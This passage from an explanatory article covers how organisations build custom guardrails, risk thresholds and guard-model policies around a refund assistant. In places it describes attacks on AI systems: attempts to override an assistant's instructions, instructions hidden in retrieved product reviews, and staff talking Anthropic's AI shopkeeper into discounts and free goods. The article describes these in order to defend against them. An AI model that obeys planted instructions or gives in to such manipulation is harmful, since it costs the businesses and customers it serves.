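# Custom guardrails for generative AI: setting risk thresholds, human review and corrective action in organisations

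## What is a guardrail, and what does an organisation add to the model maker's own safeguards?

A guardrail is a check or limit around a generative AI system that can stop an input, output or action, change it, or escalate it to a person. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which write text in answer to a request and can also operate other software, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Most organisations that use such systems rent or download the model rather than build it, and it comes with safeguards that its maker chose for customers of every kind. An airline or a bank then adds its own guardrails to fit its particular rules, legal duties and tolerance for error.

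Definitions of "guardrail" vary in breadth. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, include company policies, monitoring and even the cleaning of training data. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) includes staff training. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) limits the term to programmable rules that sit between the user and the model. Microsoft's Foundry documentation is more exact still, defining a guardrail as a named set of controls, each of which specifies the risk to detect, the points at which to scan for it and the response when it is found. The narrow sense is more useful because the error rate of such controls can be measured, unlike that of a training course. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) points out that related terms overlap with "guardrail".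 A "prompt guard", a model that inspects messages before they reach the language model, is a guardrail in the narrow sense, while an "AI gateway", the middleware that handles routing, logging and limits, is only partly one.

An imaginary retailer has an assistant that sends 100,000 replies a month about refunds and can issue refunds itself. Such products exist. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported the latest on 1 December 2026 in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*. The retailer gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, lets the assistant pay out up to $100 on its own, and wants every other case to go to staff.

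### Three layers of safeguards

The model maker trains some safeguards into the model itself. People rate sample answers, and the maker adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, so that it tends to refuse requests such as help with a burglary. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call these limits "embedded" rails and note that users cannot easily change them once the model is running. They work fairly well against plainly harmful requests. In the team's own test at NVIDIA, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with no added guardrails, blocked 93% of the prompts rated most harmful.

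The provider usually runs general filters, which are separate models that classify the main model's inputs and outputs. Some of Microsoft's filters grade text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and others check for attempts to trick the model. Only customers Microsoft has approved may switch the filters off on the models it sells directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same arrangement as defence in depth, in which OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and also uses classifiers to catch unsafe messages.

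An organisation's own checks differ from the provider's filters because the organisation writes the rules, even when it uses another company's software to enforce them. For example, Microsoft sells a tool that compares an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls with policies the customer defines, so a retailer that uses it is adding its own checks. Deployers have more control over these checks than over anything in the model. The Association of Banks in Singapore notes that banks control how they build, deploy and use a system, while the developers of the underlying models mainly manage the earlier design and data stages.

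On Microsoft's platform, adding a guardrail to an agent, meaning a system that can use tools, can weaken its protection. The customer's guardrail fully replaces the one on the underlying model, even if the new one is weaker, and any point for which the new guardrail has no control goes unscanned. A team that adds a guardrail therefore has to check which protections it removes. Some controls do not run on agents at all. For now these include the grounding check, which tests whether a given source supports the claims in an answer.

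### What general filters miss

A general filter should pass the message "Of course, I'll refund that for you today" because it contains no hate, violence or sexual content. In most shops it would be good service, but it breaks the retailer's refund rules if the assistant sends it 40 days after delivery.

The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the same site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied, and spent months trying to get the money. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it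 was not liable for the chatbot's information, and awarded $650.88 in damages. PYMNTS, in *Courts to Companies* (2026), still treats the ruling as the reference case for invented policies. The ruling is better evidence about liability than about language models, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and a scripted one could have given the same answer.

Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that employees got numerous discount codes from the AI shopkeeper over Slack, and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes sales "at a substantial loss". The discounts harmed only the shop, and no general filter screens for that kind of harm.

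Guard models are AI models that judge whether another model's input or output breaks a rule. Ordinary ones check for fixed categories of harm, and *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) places refund offers "far outside the scope" of those categories. The paper also measures this gap with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a check misses violations or flags acceptable text. LlamaGuard3, one of Meta's guard models, averaged 72.1 on six tests of general safety but scored 13.1 on 543 conversations under custom policies. Some of that fall must come from a harder test, with long policies and users who try to argue the assistant out of its rules. But this probably doesn't explain most of it, because GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, fell only from 76.9 to 70.1.

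General filters also block acceptable content. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a clinic that may want to block sexual content but still discuss anatomy. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) lists this over-refusal among the drawbacks of ready-made safeguards, along with vague principles that the customer cannot adjust. The team, at IBM Research, also found hardly any public training data for some business rules, such as how an assistant should handle questions about competitors.

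Tools have closed this gap slowly. The simplest filters look for listed words or phrases, and a filter on the word "refund" would flag nearly every message the retailer's assistant sends. Classifiers that learn from labelled examples do better, but those available by 2023 came from the moderation of online posts, and each enforced a single fixed policy. In October 2023, Rebedea and colleagues described NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, which lets developers write their own rules as dialogue flows that run outside the model. Two months later, in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) adapted one of Meta's language models to judge conversations under six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content and criminal planning, with separate instructions for the user's message and the assistant's reply. Developers could already put other categories into the instructions,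 though the score of 13.1 for a later version suggests that this did not work well. More recent guard models take a written policy from the user along with the text to judge. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and began supplying ready-written policies with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### Where a check can sit

A customer of the retailer asks for a refund on an $80 kettle that arrived 40 days ago. Before the message reaches the model, an input check can mask any card number and look for attempts to override the assistant's instructions. This message is harmless and goes through.

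The system then fetches documents, in this case the refund policy and the order record. A check on these documents is easy to leave out, but without one the model can give a wrong answer by faithfully following the wrong document. If last year's policy, with a 60-day window, is still in the files, checking dates can exclude it. A check on retrieved documents can also look for instructions that an outsider has hidden in a text, such as a product review, hoping the model will follow them.

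Next the model proposes a call to the payment software with the order number and the sum of $80. An action check compares the request with the order record. The sum is under the limit but the order is too old, so the check stops the payment and sends the case to staff. The check does not have to judge what any text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use tools, concludes that a system can enforce spending caps, rate limits and similar limits exactly. As long as the order record is right, the check will block this payment whatever text the model produces.

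Last, the model drafts a reply, and an output check runs before the customer gets it. The draft might promise the money within five days. Recognising a promise requires understanding what the sentence means, so the retailer needs a guard model or a person for this check, and either can be wrong.

Neither the action check nor the output check can replace the other. With only the action check, the chatbot can still promise a customer in writing a refund that the retailer has blocked, which is roughly what happened to Air Canada. If the retailer checks only the output, the refund may have gone out before there is a reply to inspect. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the current documentation of the NeMo toolkit, describes input and output checks as the most common, and they may be enough for a chatbot that takes no actions. Microsoft has controls that run before the agent calls a tool and on whatever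 the tool returns, which can include retrieved documents.

### Counting what a check gets wrong

These checks are meant to prevent hallucination, bias and drift. A hallucination is an output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact, such as a refund window that the retailer never offered. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, such as refusing the same request more often when customers write imperfect English. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model, the checks or the reviewers that alters the system's error rate. A check on a single reply can catch a hallucination, but bias and drift usually show only across many replies.

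Checks also fail, either by letting a violation through (a miss) or by flagging an acceptable output (a false alarm). Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly replies break a rule, and a guard model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply breaks a rule | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Reply is acceptable | 1,980 (false alarms) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
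| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the check catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 900 of 2,880, or 31%. More than two in three alarms are false, even though the guard model is right about 98% of acceptable replies, because acceptable replies outnumber violations 99 to 1. The 2% it gets wrong come to 1,980 false alarms, more than the 900 violations it catches. If the retailer raises recall to 95%, precision rises only to 32%. If it halves the rate of false alarms instead, precision rises to 48%.

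Published results can look far better than this, even when the checks are no better, because violations make up a larger share of the test set. Rebedea and colleagues tested their checks on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With both input and output checks on, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones, so about 98% of its blocks were right. At the retailer, where one reply in a hundred breaks a rule, the same two rates would mean that only 33% of blocks were right. To interpret a vendor's figures, an organisation needs to know what share of the test set consisted of violations.

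Adjusting the guard model's sensitivity only trades one error for the other. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable text, as Krantz and Jonker explain. *What Can Be Enforced?* adds that, for a single judgement of meaning on fixed information, each rate of false blocks has a minimum rate of misses that no rule can beat. To improve on that limit, the retailer would have to give the check more information, perhaps the order record alongside the reply.

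If the retailer holds back every reply that the guard model flags, the number of violations reaching customers each month falls from 1,000 to 100, which is about one in every thousand replies they receive. The retailer also holds back 1,980 acceptable replies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong statement about refunds costs the retailer and on its risk tolerance, the measurable limit it has set on errors.

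## How does an organisation decide how much risk to accept?

The retailer's guard model still lets about 100 wrong replies a month reach customers. Whether that is too many depends on how much risk the retailer is willing to accept, and testing the model can't determine that. Companies usually start with a risk appetite, a general statement of the kinds and amount of risk they are willing to take to reach their goals. They then turn it into a measurable limit, called a risk tolerance. An indicator measures how close the system is to that limit, and a threshold is the value of the indicator at which someone has to act.

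### From appetite to threshold

An organisation's leaders should set its risk appetite. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, senior leaders set the appetite and the tolerance levels, and AI governance officers put the policies into practice. Security MEA's *Building Effective Risk Monitoring in AI Governance Programs*, a trade article, advises managers in charge of data to work on the appetite with the legal, compliance and security teams, so that no department decides it alone.

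The retailer's board will accept an occasional mistake in a written reply if customers get immediate answers, but it does not want software to pay out large sums unsupervised. Its senior managers set two tolerances on this basis. At most 1 reply in 1,000 may misstate the refund terms, and a person must approve any refund above $200. The assistant can currently pay up to $100 on its own, which is a threshold within the second tolerance. The refunds team started low and can raise the threshold to as much as $200 without going back to the board.

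| | What the assistant writes | What the assistant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Occasional errors are acceptable in return for quick answers | Small losses are acceptable, large unsupervised payments are not |
| Risk tolerance | At most 1 reply in 1,000 misstates refund terms | No refund above $200 without a person |
| Indicator | Errors that staff find in a monthly random sample of 5,000 sent replies | Payments above $200 with no approver in the payment log |
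| Threshold | Three errors in the sample start an investigation | Any request above $100 goes to staff, and one unapproved payment above $200 suspends payments |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 needs a stated denominator. Suppose the 100 replies that the guard model misses all misstate refund terms. If staff review every flagged reply, sending the good ones and correcting the bad ones, customers get 100,000 replies with 100 errors, and the retailer is exactly at its limit. If the system discards flagged replies instead, customers get 97,120 replies with the same 100 errors, which is 1.03 in 1,000 and over the limit. If only 40,000 of the 100,000 replies state any refund terms, the error rate among those is 2.5 in 1,000. One reason to write the denominator down before launch is that a manager could otherwise pick the most flattering one after seeing the results.

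To adapt a company's risk appetite to AI, IBM suggests using hallucination rates as an indicator, limiting dependence on a single vendor, and setting thresholds for how often attempts to override a model's instructions succeed. The retailer cannot use the guard model to measure its own hallucination rate, because the errors that reach customers are the ones the guard model missed, so staff have to read a sample of what customers received.

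Reading 5,000 replies a month at a minute each takes about 83 hours. If the true error rate is exactly at the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size contains five errors on average, but by chance the count falls below a threshold of five in 44% of months. A threshold of three triggers in 88% of months at that error rate. It also triggers in 46% of months when the true rate is only half the limit, which is acceptable as long as three errors lead only to an investigation. Cutting the sample to save money soon makes it useless, because 500 replies contain no errors in 61% of months even when the retailer is at its limit.

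### Rates, prohibitions and legal duties

The retailer sets a maximum rate for wrong statements and expects some every month, but it prohibits any payment above its limit, and a single breach of that limit means that something is broken. A prohibition suits payments because software can enforce a cap exactly. Checks on wording will always miss some errors, so a policy of "zero tolerance" for wrong statements could only commit the retailer to act on every one it finds. A retailer that could not accept any misstatements would have to change the design, for example by having the assistant paste the published refund terms instead of paraphrasing them, though it might still paste them in reply to the wrong question.

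Prohibitions also need careful wording. If the $200 limit applies to each payment, the assistant can refund a $270 order in three payments of $90 without reaching the limit. The retailer has to set the limit per order, and perhaps also per customer per month.

In an error rate, a wrong statement about a $20 toaster counts as much as one about a $2,000 sofa, so a company can stay within its tolerance in a month when its few errors are all expensive. The cap on payments limits losses from money the assistant pays out itself, but not from promises it makes in writing. A retailer that sells sofas might therefore want to set a lower error rate for replies about expensive orders, or have a person handle them.

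The law already sets some of these limits. If buyers have a legal right to cancel an online order within 14 days, the retailer cannot offer them only seven. The extra 16 days in its 30-day window are its own choice, as is the $200 cap. The retailer may also plan for 1 error in 1,000 because no check is perfect, but this tolerance does not remove a customer's right to a refund if the assistant wrongly refuses one during the first 14 days. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded damages over what the chatbot had told one customer, however rare such errors may have been.

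### What NIST leaves open

US federal guidance sets no numerical limit on risk, so each organisation sets its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party with a role in an AI system, to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. This definition is closer to what the retailer's board would call its risk appetite, so anyone comparing documents has to check which meaning each one uses.

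The Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), adapts the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to generative AI for organisations in every sector. The framework is voluntary, so neither it nor the profile binds a retailer to an error rate.

The accompanying Playbook, which NIST plans to update once it has revised the framework, contains more of a method. Resources for managing risk are finite, so an organisation should use them on its most serious risks. To find these, it estimates the impact and likelihood of each possible failure, combines the two by multiplication or judgement, and places the result on a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green. Under a separate heading, NIST advises organisations to understand and document their legal requirements, such as those on discrimination and privacy.

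Multiplying a risk's frequency by its cost can hide the most important difference between risks. A hundred wrong replies that cost $80 each and one mistaken payment of $8,000 both come to $8,000 a month, so they get the same score. The retailer may accept the wrong replies as a cost of business but find the single payment alarming, because next month's could be $80,000. This is a good reason to keep the prohibition on large payments separate from any score.

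NIST also lists questions for organisations to answer in their own records, including how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. NIST doesn't suggest a figure, and it would be hard to set one for a framework meant to serve both hospitals and shops.

### How ten Singapore banks sort their uses

Before an organisation sets limits for each system, it has to decide which systems need the most attention. Ten banks in Singapore, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan, developed a common approach with help from the consultancy Accenture and the country's financial regulator. They started in January 2024. Their handbook is dated May 2025, but *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, gives the publication date as 24 March 2026.

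The banks grouped more than thirty of their own uses of generative AI into seven categories: coding, transcription, translation, extracting or summarising documents, creating text and images, searching internal knowledge, and improving processes. They then picked 14 common risks. They left four of these, including data leaks and weak control over outside suppliers, to other committees of the Association of Banks in Singapore. They described nine kinds of guardrail for the remaining ten, which include hallucination, biased output and too little human oversight.

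One of the nine is governance and training, where a bank begins with risk tiering. It assesses each proposed use and assigns it a risk level, and each level can have its own controls. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends judging a use by how risky it is, whether it deals with clients or other outsiders, and how complex and predictable the technology is. A simple internal tool may need only a few cheap guardrails, while a complex one that talks to clients may need all of them. The retailer's assistant would rank near the top because it talks to customers, handles money, and runs on a model whose exact wording nobody can predict. A tool that summarises returns data for the retailer's managers would rank near the bottom.

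Each kind of guardrail comes with a rating for how complex it is to implement:

| Complexity | Kinds of guardrail |
|---|---|
| Lower | Filtering and control; prompt design (how the model's instructions are written); user feedback; telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Moderate | Governance and training; red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail); monitoring and validation; human review |
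| Higher | Customising the model itself |

These ratings are a poor guide to running costs. Human review gets the same rating as monitoring, but its cost grows with every reply. If a person takes a minute to review a reply and costs the retailer $30 an hour, approving all 100,000 replies costs $50,000 a month, compared with $2,500 for reading the monthly sample of 5,000.

Riskier uses need more expensive guardrails, and under the handbook's strictest rule, a use must be valuable enough to pay for them. In the words of the Association of Banks in Singapore, uses that are "not economically viable to implement responsibly should not be implemented at all." Suppose the assistant saves the retailer $50,000 a month in staff time, but its risk level requires a person to approve every reply, which would use up the whole saving. The retailer would have to drop the assistant or give it a narrower job,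 such as answering questions about delivery. It could not keep the assistant as it is and skip the approvals to save money.

How strict the rule is depends on how each bank tiers its own uses. A bank that puts a profitable chatbot in a low tier can easily afford the guardrails. The handbook's examples give a little protection against this. Directing users to forms may need only periodic human oversight, while approving reimbursements may call for full human monitoring. By that standard, the retailer is taking more risk than the banks might, because it lets its assistant refund up to $100 on its own. That may be reasonable for kettle refunds, but the retailer should be able to explain why.

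### What Singapore's regulator expects

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for all financial institutions in Singapore. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite, with policies and procedures to match. This fits the advice in a MAS-backed industry handbook from earlier in the year. According to the summary in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, firms should build AI risks into their existing enterprise-wide risk framework and appetite.

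According to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The parts on staff capability and on controls across a system's life apply a year later. MAS therefore expects boards to settle their risk appetite a year before the full set of controls is due. This order is sensible, though many institutions will be setting limits for chatbots that customers already rely on. The guidelines also cover AI agents, and Tan notes that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

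Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: clear accountability for oversight, managing risks throughout a system's life, managing risks from third-party AI, and proportionality. Proportionality means that an institution matches its effort to the nature and scale of its AI use, so a small broker with one internal tool can do less than a bank that automates lending.

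An institution has to judge how material each use of AI is, meaning how much it could matter if the system went wrong. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to January 2026. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance consultancy's summary of the draft, lists three factors that the assessment should cover at a minimum: impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity includes how opaque the model is and any problems with its data. Reliance is how much important decisions and customers' outcomes depend on the system.

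The factors also apply to the retailer's assistant, even though the retailer is not a financial institution. The impact of one error is modest, usually the price of a household item, and complexity is high because the assistant runs on a language model. Reliance is the factor that most clearly separates the assistant from a safer design. If the same model only drafted replies for staff to edit and send, impact per error and complexity would not change, but reliance would fall sharply and the retailer could justify fewer automatic checks. How far reliance fell would depend on whether staff actually read the drafts, and regulators have doubts about human review.

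The guidelines also address the supplier risk that the banks' working group had passed to another committee. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions answer for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. An institution must therefore decide whether a vendor's error rate is acceptable before adopting it as its own tolerance. It also needs a way to notice when the vendor changes the model. For the retailer, this means continuing the monthly sample even if the provider promises that a new version is better.

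### Guesswork, and losses that fall on customers

The retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000 is a round number that nobody calculated. A sceptic could say that the managers simply put a number on the board's feeling about risk. A proper calculation would have to multiply a guess about likelihood by a guess about impact, which would not make either more accurate. Before launch, the retailer does not know how often the assistant will be wrong, and it can hardly put a value on the trust it loses when a customer tells friends about a broken promise.

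An organisation can use staff errors as a benchmark, but NIST warns that such comparisons are difficult to make systematically, since AI systems carry out different tasks from people and do the same tasks differently. If the retailer's employees misstate refund terms in 4 emails out of 1,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the assistant may be less cautious than it seems. Employees mostly make separate mistakes, whereas an assistant that retrieves last year's refund policy can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks that day. The board can learn little about the worst day from a monthly tolerance, because two systems with the same average error rate over a year can have very different worst days.

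The better defence of the number is that if the retailer launches the assistant without one, it accepts whatever error rate the assistant has. The limit may be a guess at first, but the retailer can test it. After six months staff will have read 30,000 replies, and the complaints desk will know roughly what a wrong one costs. The managers can then tighten or relax the limit, and the board can see that they have done so. NIST expects tolerances to change over a system's life. Testing answers the objection that the limit is guesswork reasonably well for small, frequent errors. It answers it much less well for rare disasters, which may not appear in any sample, and for those a prohibition is safer than an estimated rate.

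The objection about customers is harder to answer. Suppose that 60 of the month's 100 wrong replies promise refunds that the rules do not allow, the other 40 refuse refunds that customers are owed, and each refund is $80. Honouring the false promises would cost the retailer $4,800. The false refusals would cost customers $3,200, which the retailer would keep. A retailer that set its tolerance by its own costs alone would work hard to stop false promises but have no financial reason to stop false refusals.

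Customers can complain only if they know that something went wrong. NIST recommends that organisations give affected people ways to send feedback, contest outcomes and opt out of the system, and courts and tribunals can make a company bear a customer's loss, as happened to Air Canada. But customers will often believe the assistant when it refuses them in a polite and confident message, and few will go to a tribunal over a small purchase.

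A retailer that takes the objection seriously can count its customers' losses as its own and set a stricter limit on wrongful refusals, say 25 a month. The general sample is too small to check this, because at that limit 5,000 replies would contain only one or two wrongful refusals. But if 10,000 of the monthly replies are refusals, staff can draw a separate sample of 2,000 refusals and expect to find five errors at the limit, the same number as in the general sample. At a minute per reply, this costs another $1,000 a month.

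Customers would still have no say in the figure, since senior leaders set it. NIST also suggests that organisations adopt policies on whether to make test results and audits public. If the retailer published its error rate for refusals, a customer who was refused an $800 refund could use it to decide whether to accept the assistant's answer or ask for a person.

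## How are an organisation's rules turned into automatic checks?

The retailer's board wants the assistant to "treat customers fairly on refunds". Software cannot test a reply for fairness until someone has defined an unfair reply. OpenAI warns that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules, and that the resulting filters can leave gaps or block too much.

### Writing a rule that software can apply

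An unfair reply might promise a refund that the retailer won't pay, or refuse one that the customer is owed. The retailer has set separate limits for these mistakes, so it writes one rule for wrong promises (R1) and another for wrong refusals (R2). Neither rule covers unequal treatment of similar customers, which can be detected only by comparing many replies.

A first draft of R1 could be "Do not promise refunds after 30 days". This leaves unclear whether "You should be able to get your money back" is a promise, and it omits that the 30 days run from delivery. The retailer adds the starting point and decides that any wording that leads a customer to expect money is a promise. Its order software also calculates the number of days since delivery and attaches it to the reply, because a language model could get the subtraction wrong.

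OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples close to the line. In that form, R1 looks like this:

> Rule R1, version 3. Judge the reply using the day count attached to it, which is the number of days since delivery. A promise is any wording that would lead a customer to expect money back. Return one label and nothing else. Return R1 if the reply promises a refund and the day count is above 30. Return OK if the reply promises no refund, or if the day count is 30 or less. Return REVIEW if the reply promises a refund and the day count is missing. At day 40, "Of course, I'll refund that today" and "You should get your money back" are R1, while "I'm afraid the 30 days are over" and "I'll ask a colleague whether we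 can make an exception" are OK.

The last example is the hardest, because some customers will take the offer to ask as a yes. Another shop might reasonably label it R1. Either label works as long as the retailer chooses one and writes it down. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to manual review, which the REVIEW label does here.

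There is good evidence that AI models apply a rule more accurately when it comes with examples of what does and doesn't break it. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on synthetic actions by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. The models judged each action against rules such as one on permanently deleting data. They were given either a one-sentence definition of each rule or the definition plus examples and counterexamples. With definitions alone, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the violations but wrongly flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions. With the examples added, it caught 98.2% and wrongly flagged only 4.8%. All 23 models caught a larger share of the violations when given the examples.

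Part of this gain comes from the test's design. The correct answers followed the fuller text, so some "misses" under the short definitions were defensible readings of a vague sentence. But the retailer's first draft of R1 is vague in the same way, so a guard model may classify borderline cases differently from how the retailer wants. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, recall on the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, so they were not simply matching familiar words.

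### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a text or a number with a pattern, a list, an amount or a required format. The retailer can use a pattern to find anything shaped like a card number, a list to find the names of recalled products, and a format check to reject a payment request that has no order number. Such rules run almost instantly and give the same result every time, and an engineer can see exactly what triggered one.

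Pattern-based rules fail when the meaning depends on context. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) describe a check that stops developers from pasting passwords and confidential data into coding agents, and note that a pattern cannot distinguish a live key from a placeholder in a manual. A pattern for refund promises would have to cover "money back", "reimburse" and "we'll make it right", and would still flag "we can't reimburse you for this". It makes sense for the retailer to use fixed rules for anything it can express as a number, such as the day count, and a model only for the wording.

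### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. As OpenAI explains, it never sees the policy and has to infer the rule from differences between the acceptable and unacceptable texts. This can work very well with enough labels. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, compared several kinds of model on 616 questions from bank customers, each belonging to one of 77 topics. A small language model fine-tuned on labelled questions got 95.0% right, compared with 82.1% for an earlier version of Jev, which had no such training. A classifier without labels for the task got 68.3%.

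The retailer would struggle to train a classifier for R1. Only about 1 reply in 100 breaks any rule, so its staff would have to read a month's 100,000 replies, at a cost of $50,000, to find 1,000 real violations. If the board then extended the refund window to 60 days, many of the labels would be wrong and the retailer would have to retrain the classifier.

A trained classifier is better suited to recognising which replies state any refund terms. If 40,000 of the monthly replies do, a random sample of 2,000 monthly replies would include about 800 of them, and labelling the sample would cost about $1,000. The labels would still be correct if the refund window changed.

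### gpt-oss-safeguard and other models that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the rule as text each time it runs, so the retailer can change a rule without retraining the model. Anyone can download it in either of two sizes. The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, while the smaller one responds faster, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI's page for the larger version.

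The organisation puts its policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to judge in the user message. The model reasons through the policy and any edge cases in a separate channel, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Low effort gives faster answers on simple cases, and high effort lets the model weigh more sections of the policy against each other. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

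The verdict can be a single digit, a label with the rule's number, or a longer record with a short justification. OpenAI recommends the justification because the model then reasons more carefully. The justification also helps staff find out why a good reply was held back, but they shouldn't rely on it too much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

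OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, though the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. A policy needs enough detail to guide the model, but too much text can confuse it. R1 is well below this range, so the retailer has room for more borderline examples. The advice rests on "early testing", and Park and colleagues got good results from the smaller model with a policy of about 1,200 tokens, so the range is better treated as a starting point than as a limit.

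Adding policies to the same request reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI calls the loss small but meaningful, yet in its own test the larger model's answers were right under every policy supplied 46.3% of the time. The retailer can avoid the problem by checking R1 and R2 in separate requests.

A policy's layout may matter less than its length. Park and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy for a policy in plain text with headings and 90.7% for the same content in JSON, a format for structured data. But the JSON version stopped 92.7% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 1.3% of the harmless ones, which alone would give an accuracy of about 96%. Most of the gap probably comes from prompts that the model marked for review, which can count as errors in the accuracy figure but not in the other two rates. Beno found that three strong models did about equally well with lists of examples and with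 paragraphs.

OpenAI's launch announcement reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. The guide gives a lower threshold of thousands of examples. gpt-oss-safeguard suits rules that are new, change often or have too few examples for training, where a short delay is acceptable. All of this is true of R1, except that a delay may not be acceptable.

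A guard model can also fail to return a readable verdict. In Park and colleagues' test, about 10% of the smaller model's responses were in the wrong format, and the team recovered the verdicts with a second method of reading them. Their system blocks the text if it can't read a verdict or if the model takes longer than ten seconds. If the retailer used the same blocking rule without the second method, it could hold back about 10,000 replies a month because of formatting alone.

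A newer kind of model returns a number instead of text. The AI company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026 and calls it a "System One" model, though many people prefer "decision model". A developer sends Jev a text with one or more questions and gets back probabilities, such as 0.93 that a reply breaks R1 (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Jev is very cheap and fast, but it gives no reasons, which Willison considers a step back towards black boxes.

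Rule writers also need to name the answers carefully. When Rafe and Das swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two answers but kept the answers' descriptions the same, Jev changed its answer in about half of a set of workflow decisions. Neutral names such as digits had almost no effect, so they are safer than a "yes" that means "acceptable" in one rule and "violation" in the next.

### Scripted dialogue flows

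A dialogue flow sets the order of steps in a conversation. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, developers write flows in a small language called Colang. In the example in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the bot returns the user's greeting and then asks how they are. In the retailer's refund flow, the assistant could ask for the order number, look up the delivery date and, if more than 30 days have passed, pass the customer to staff.

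Before a flow can start, the toolkit has to identify what the customer wants. Rebedea and colleagues describe how it finds similar sample messages and gives them to the language model, which reduces the new message to a short standard form, such as "ask for refund". If the form matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise, the language model chooses the next step. In their example, a travel assistant with a flow for bus tickets should produce a similar flow when a customer wants a flight.

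Flows work well for short procedures in which the order matters, such as confirming who the customer is before discussing an order. They are weakest when a customer does something the developer did not expect, because control then passes back to the language model. For example, a message that asks for both store credit and a repair may match the wrong flow or none. The survey *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) lists unforeseen situations among the problems that still need research. The retailer should therefore keep R1 as a check on the final reply even if it scripts the refund conversation.

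### What a cloud service lets a customer configure

Organisations can also rent ready-made checks. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, lists the settings of its Bedrock Guardrails service. The retailer might fill them in like this:

| Setting | Possible entry for the retailer |
|---|---|
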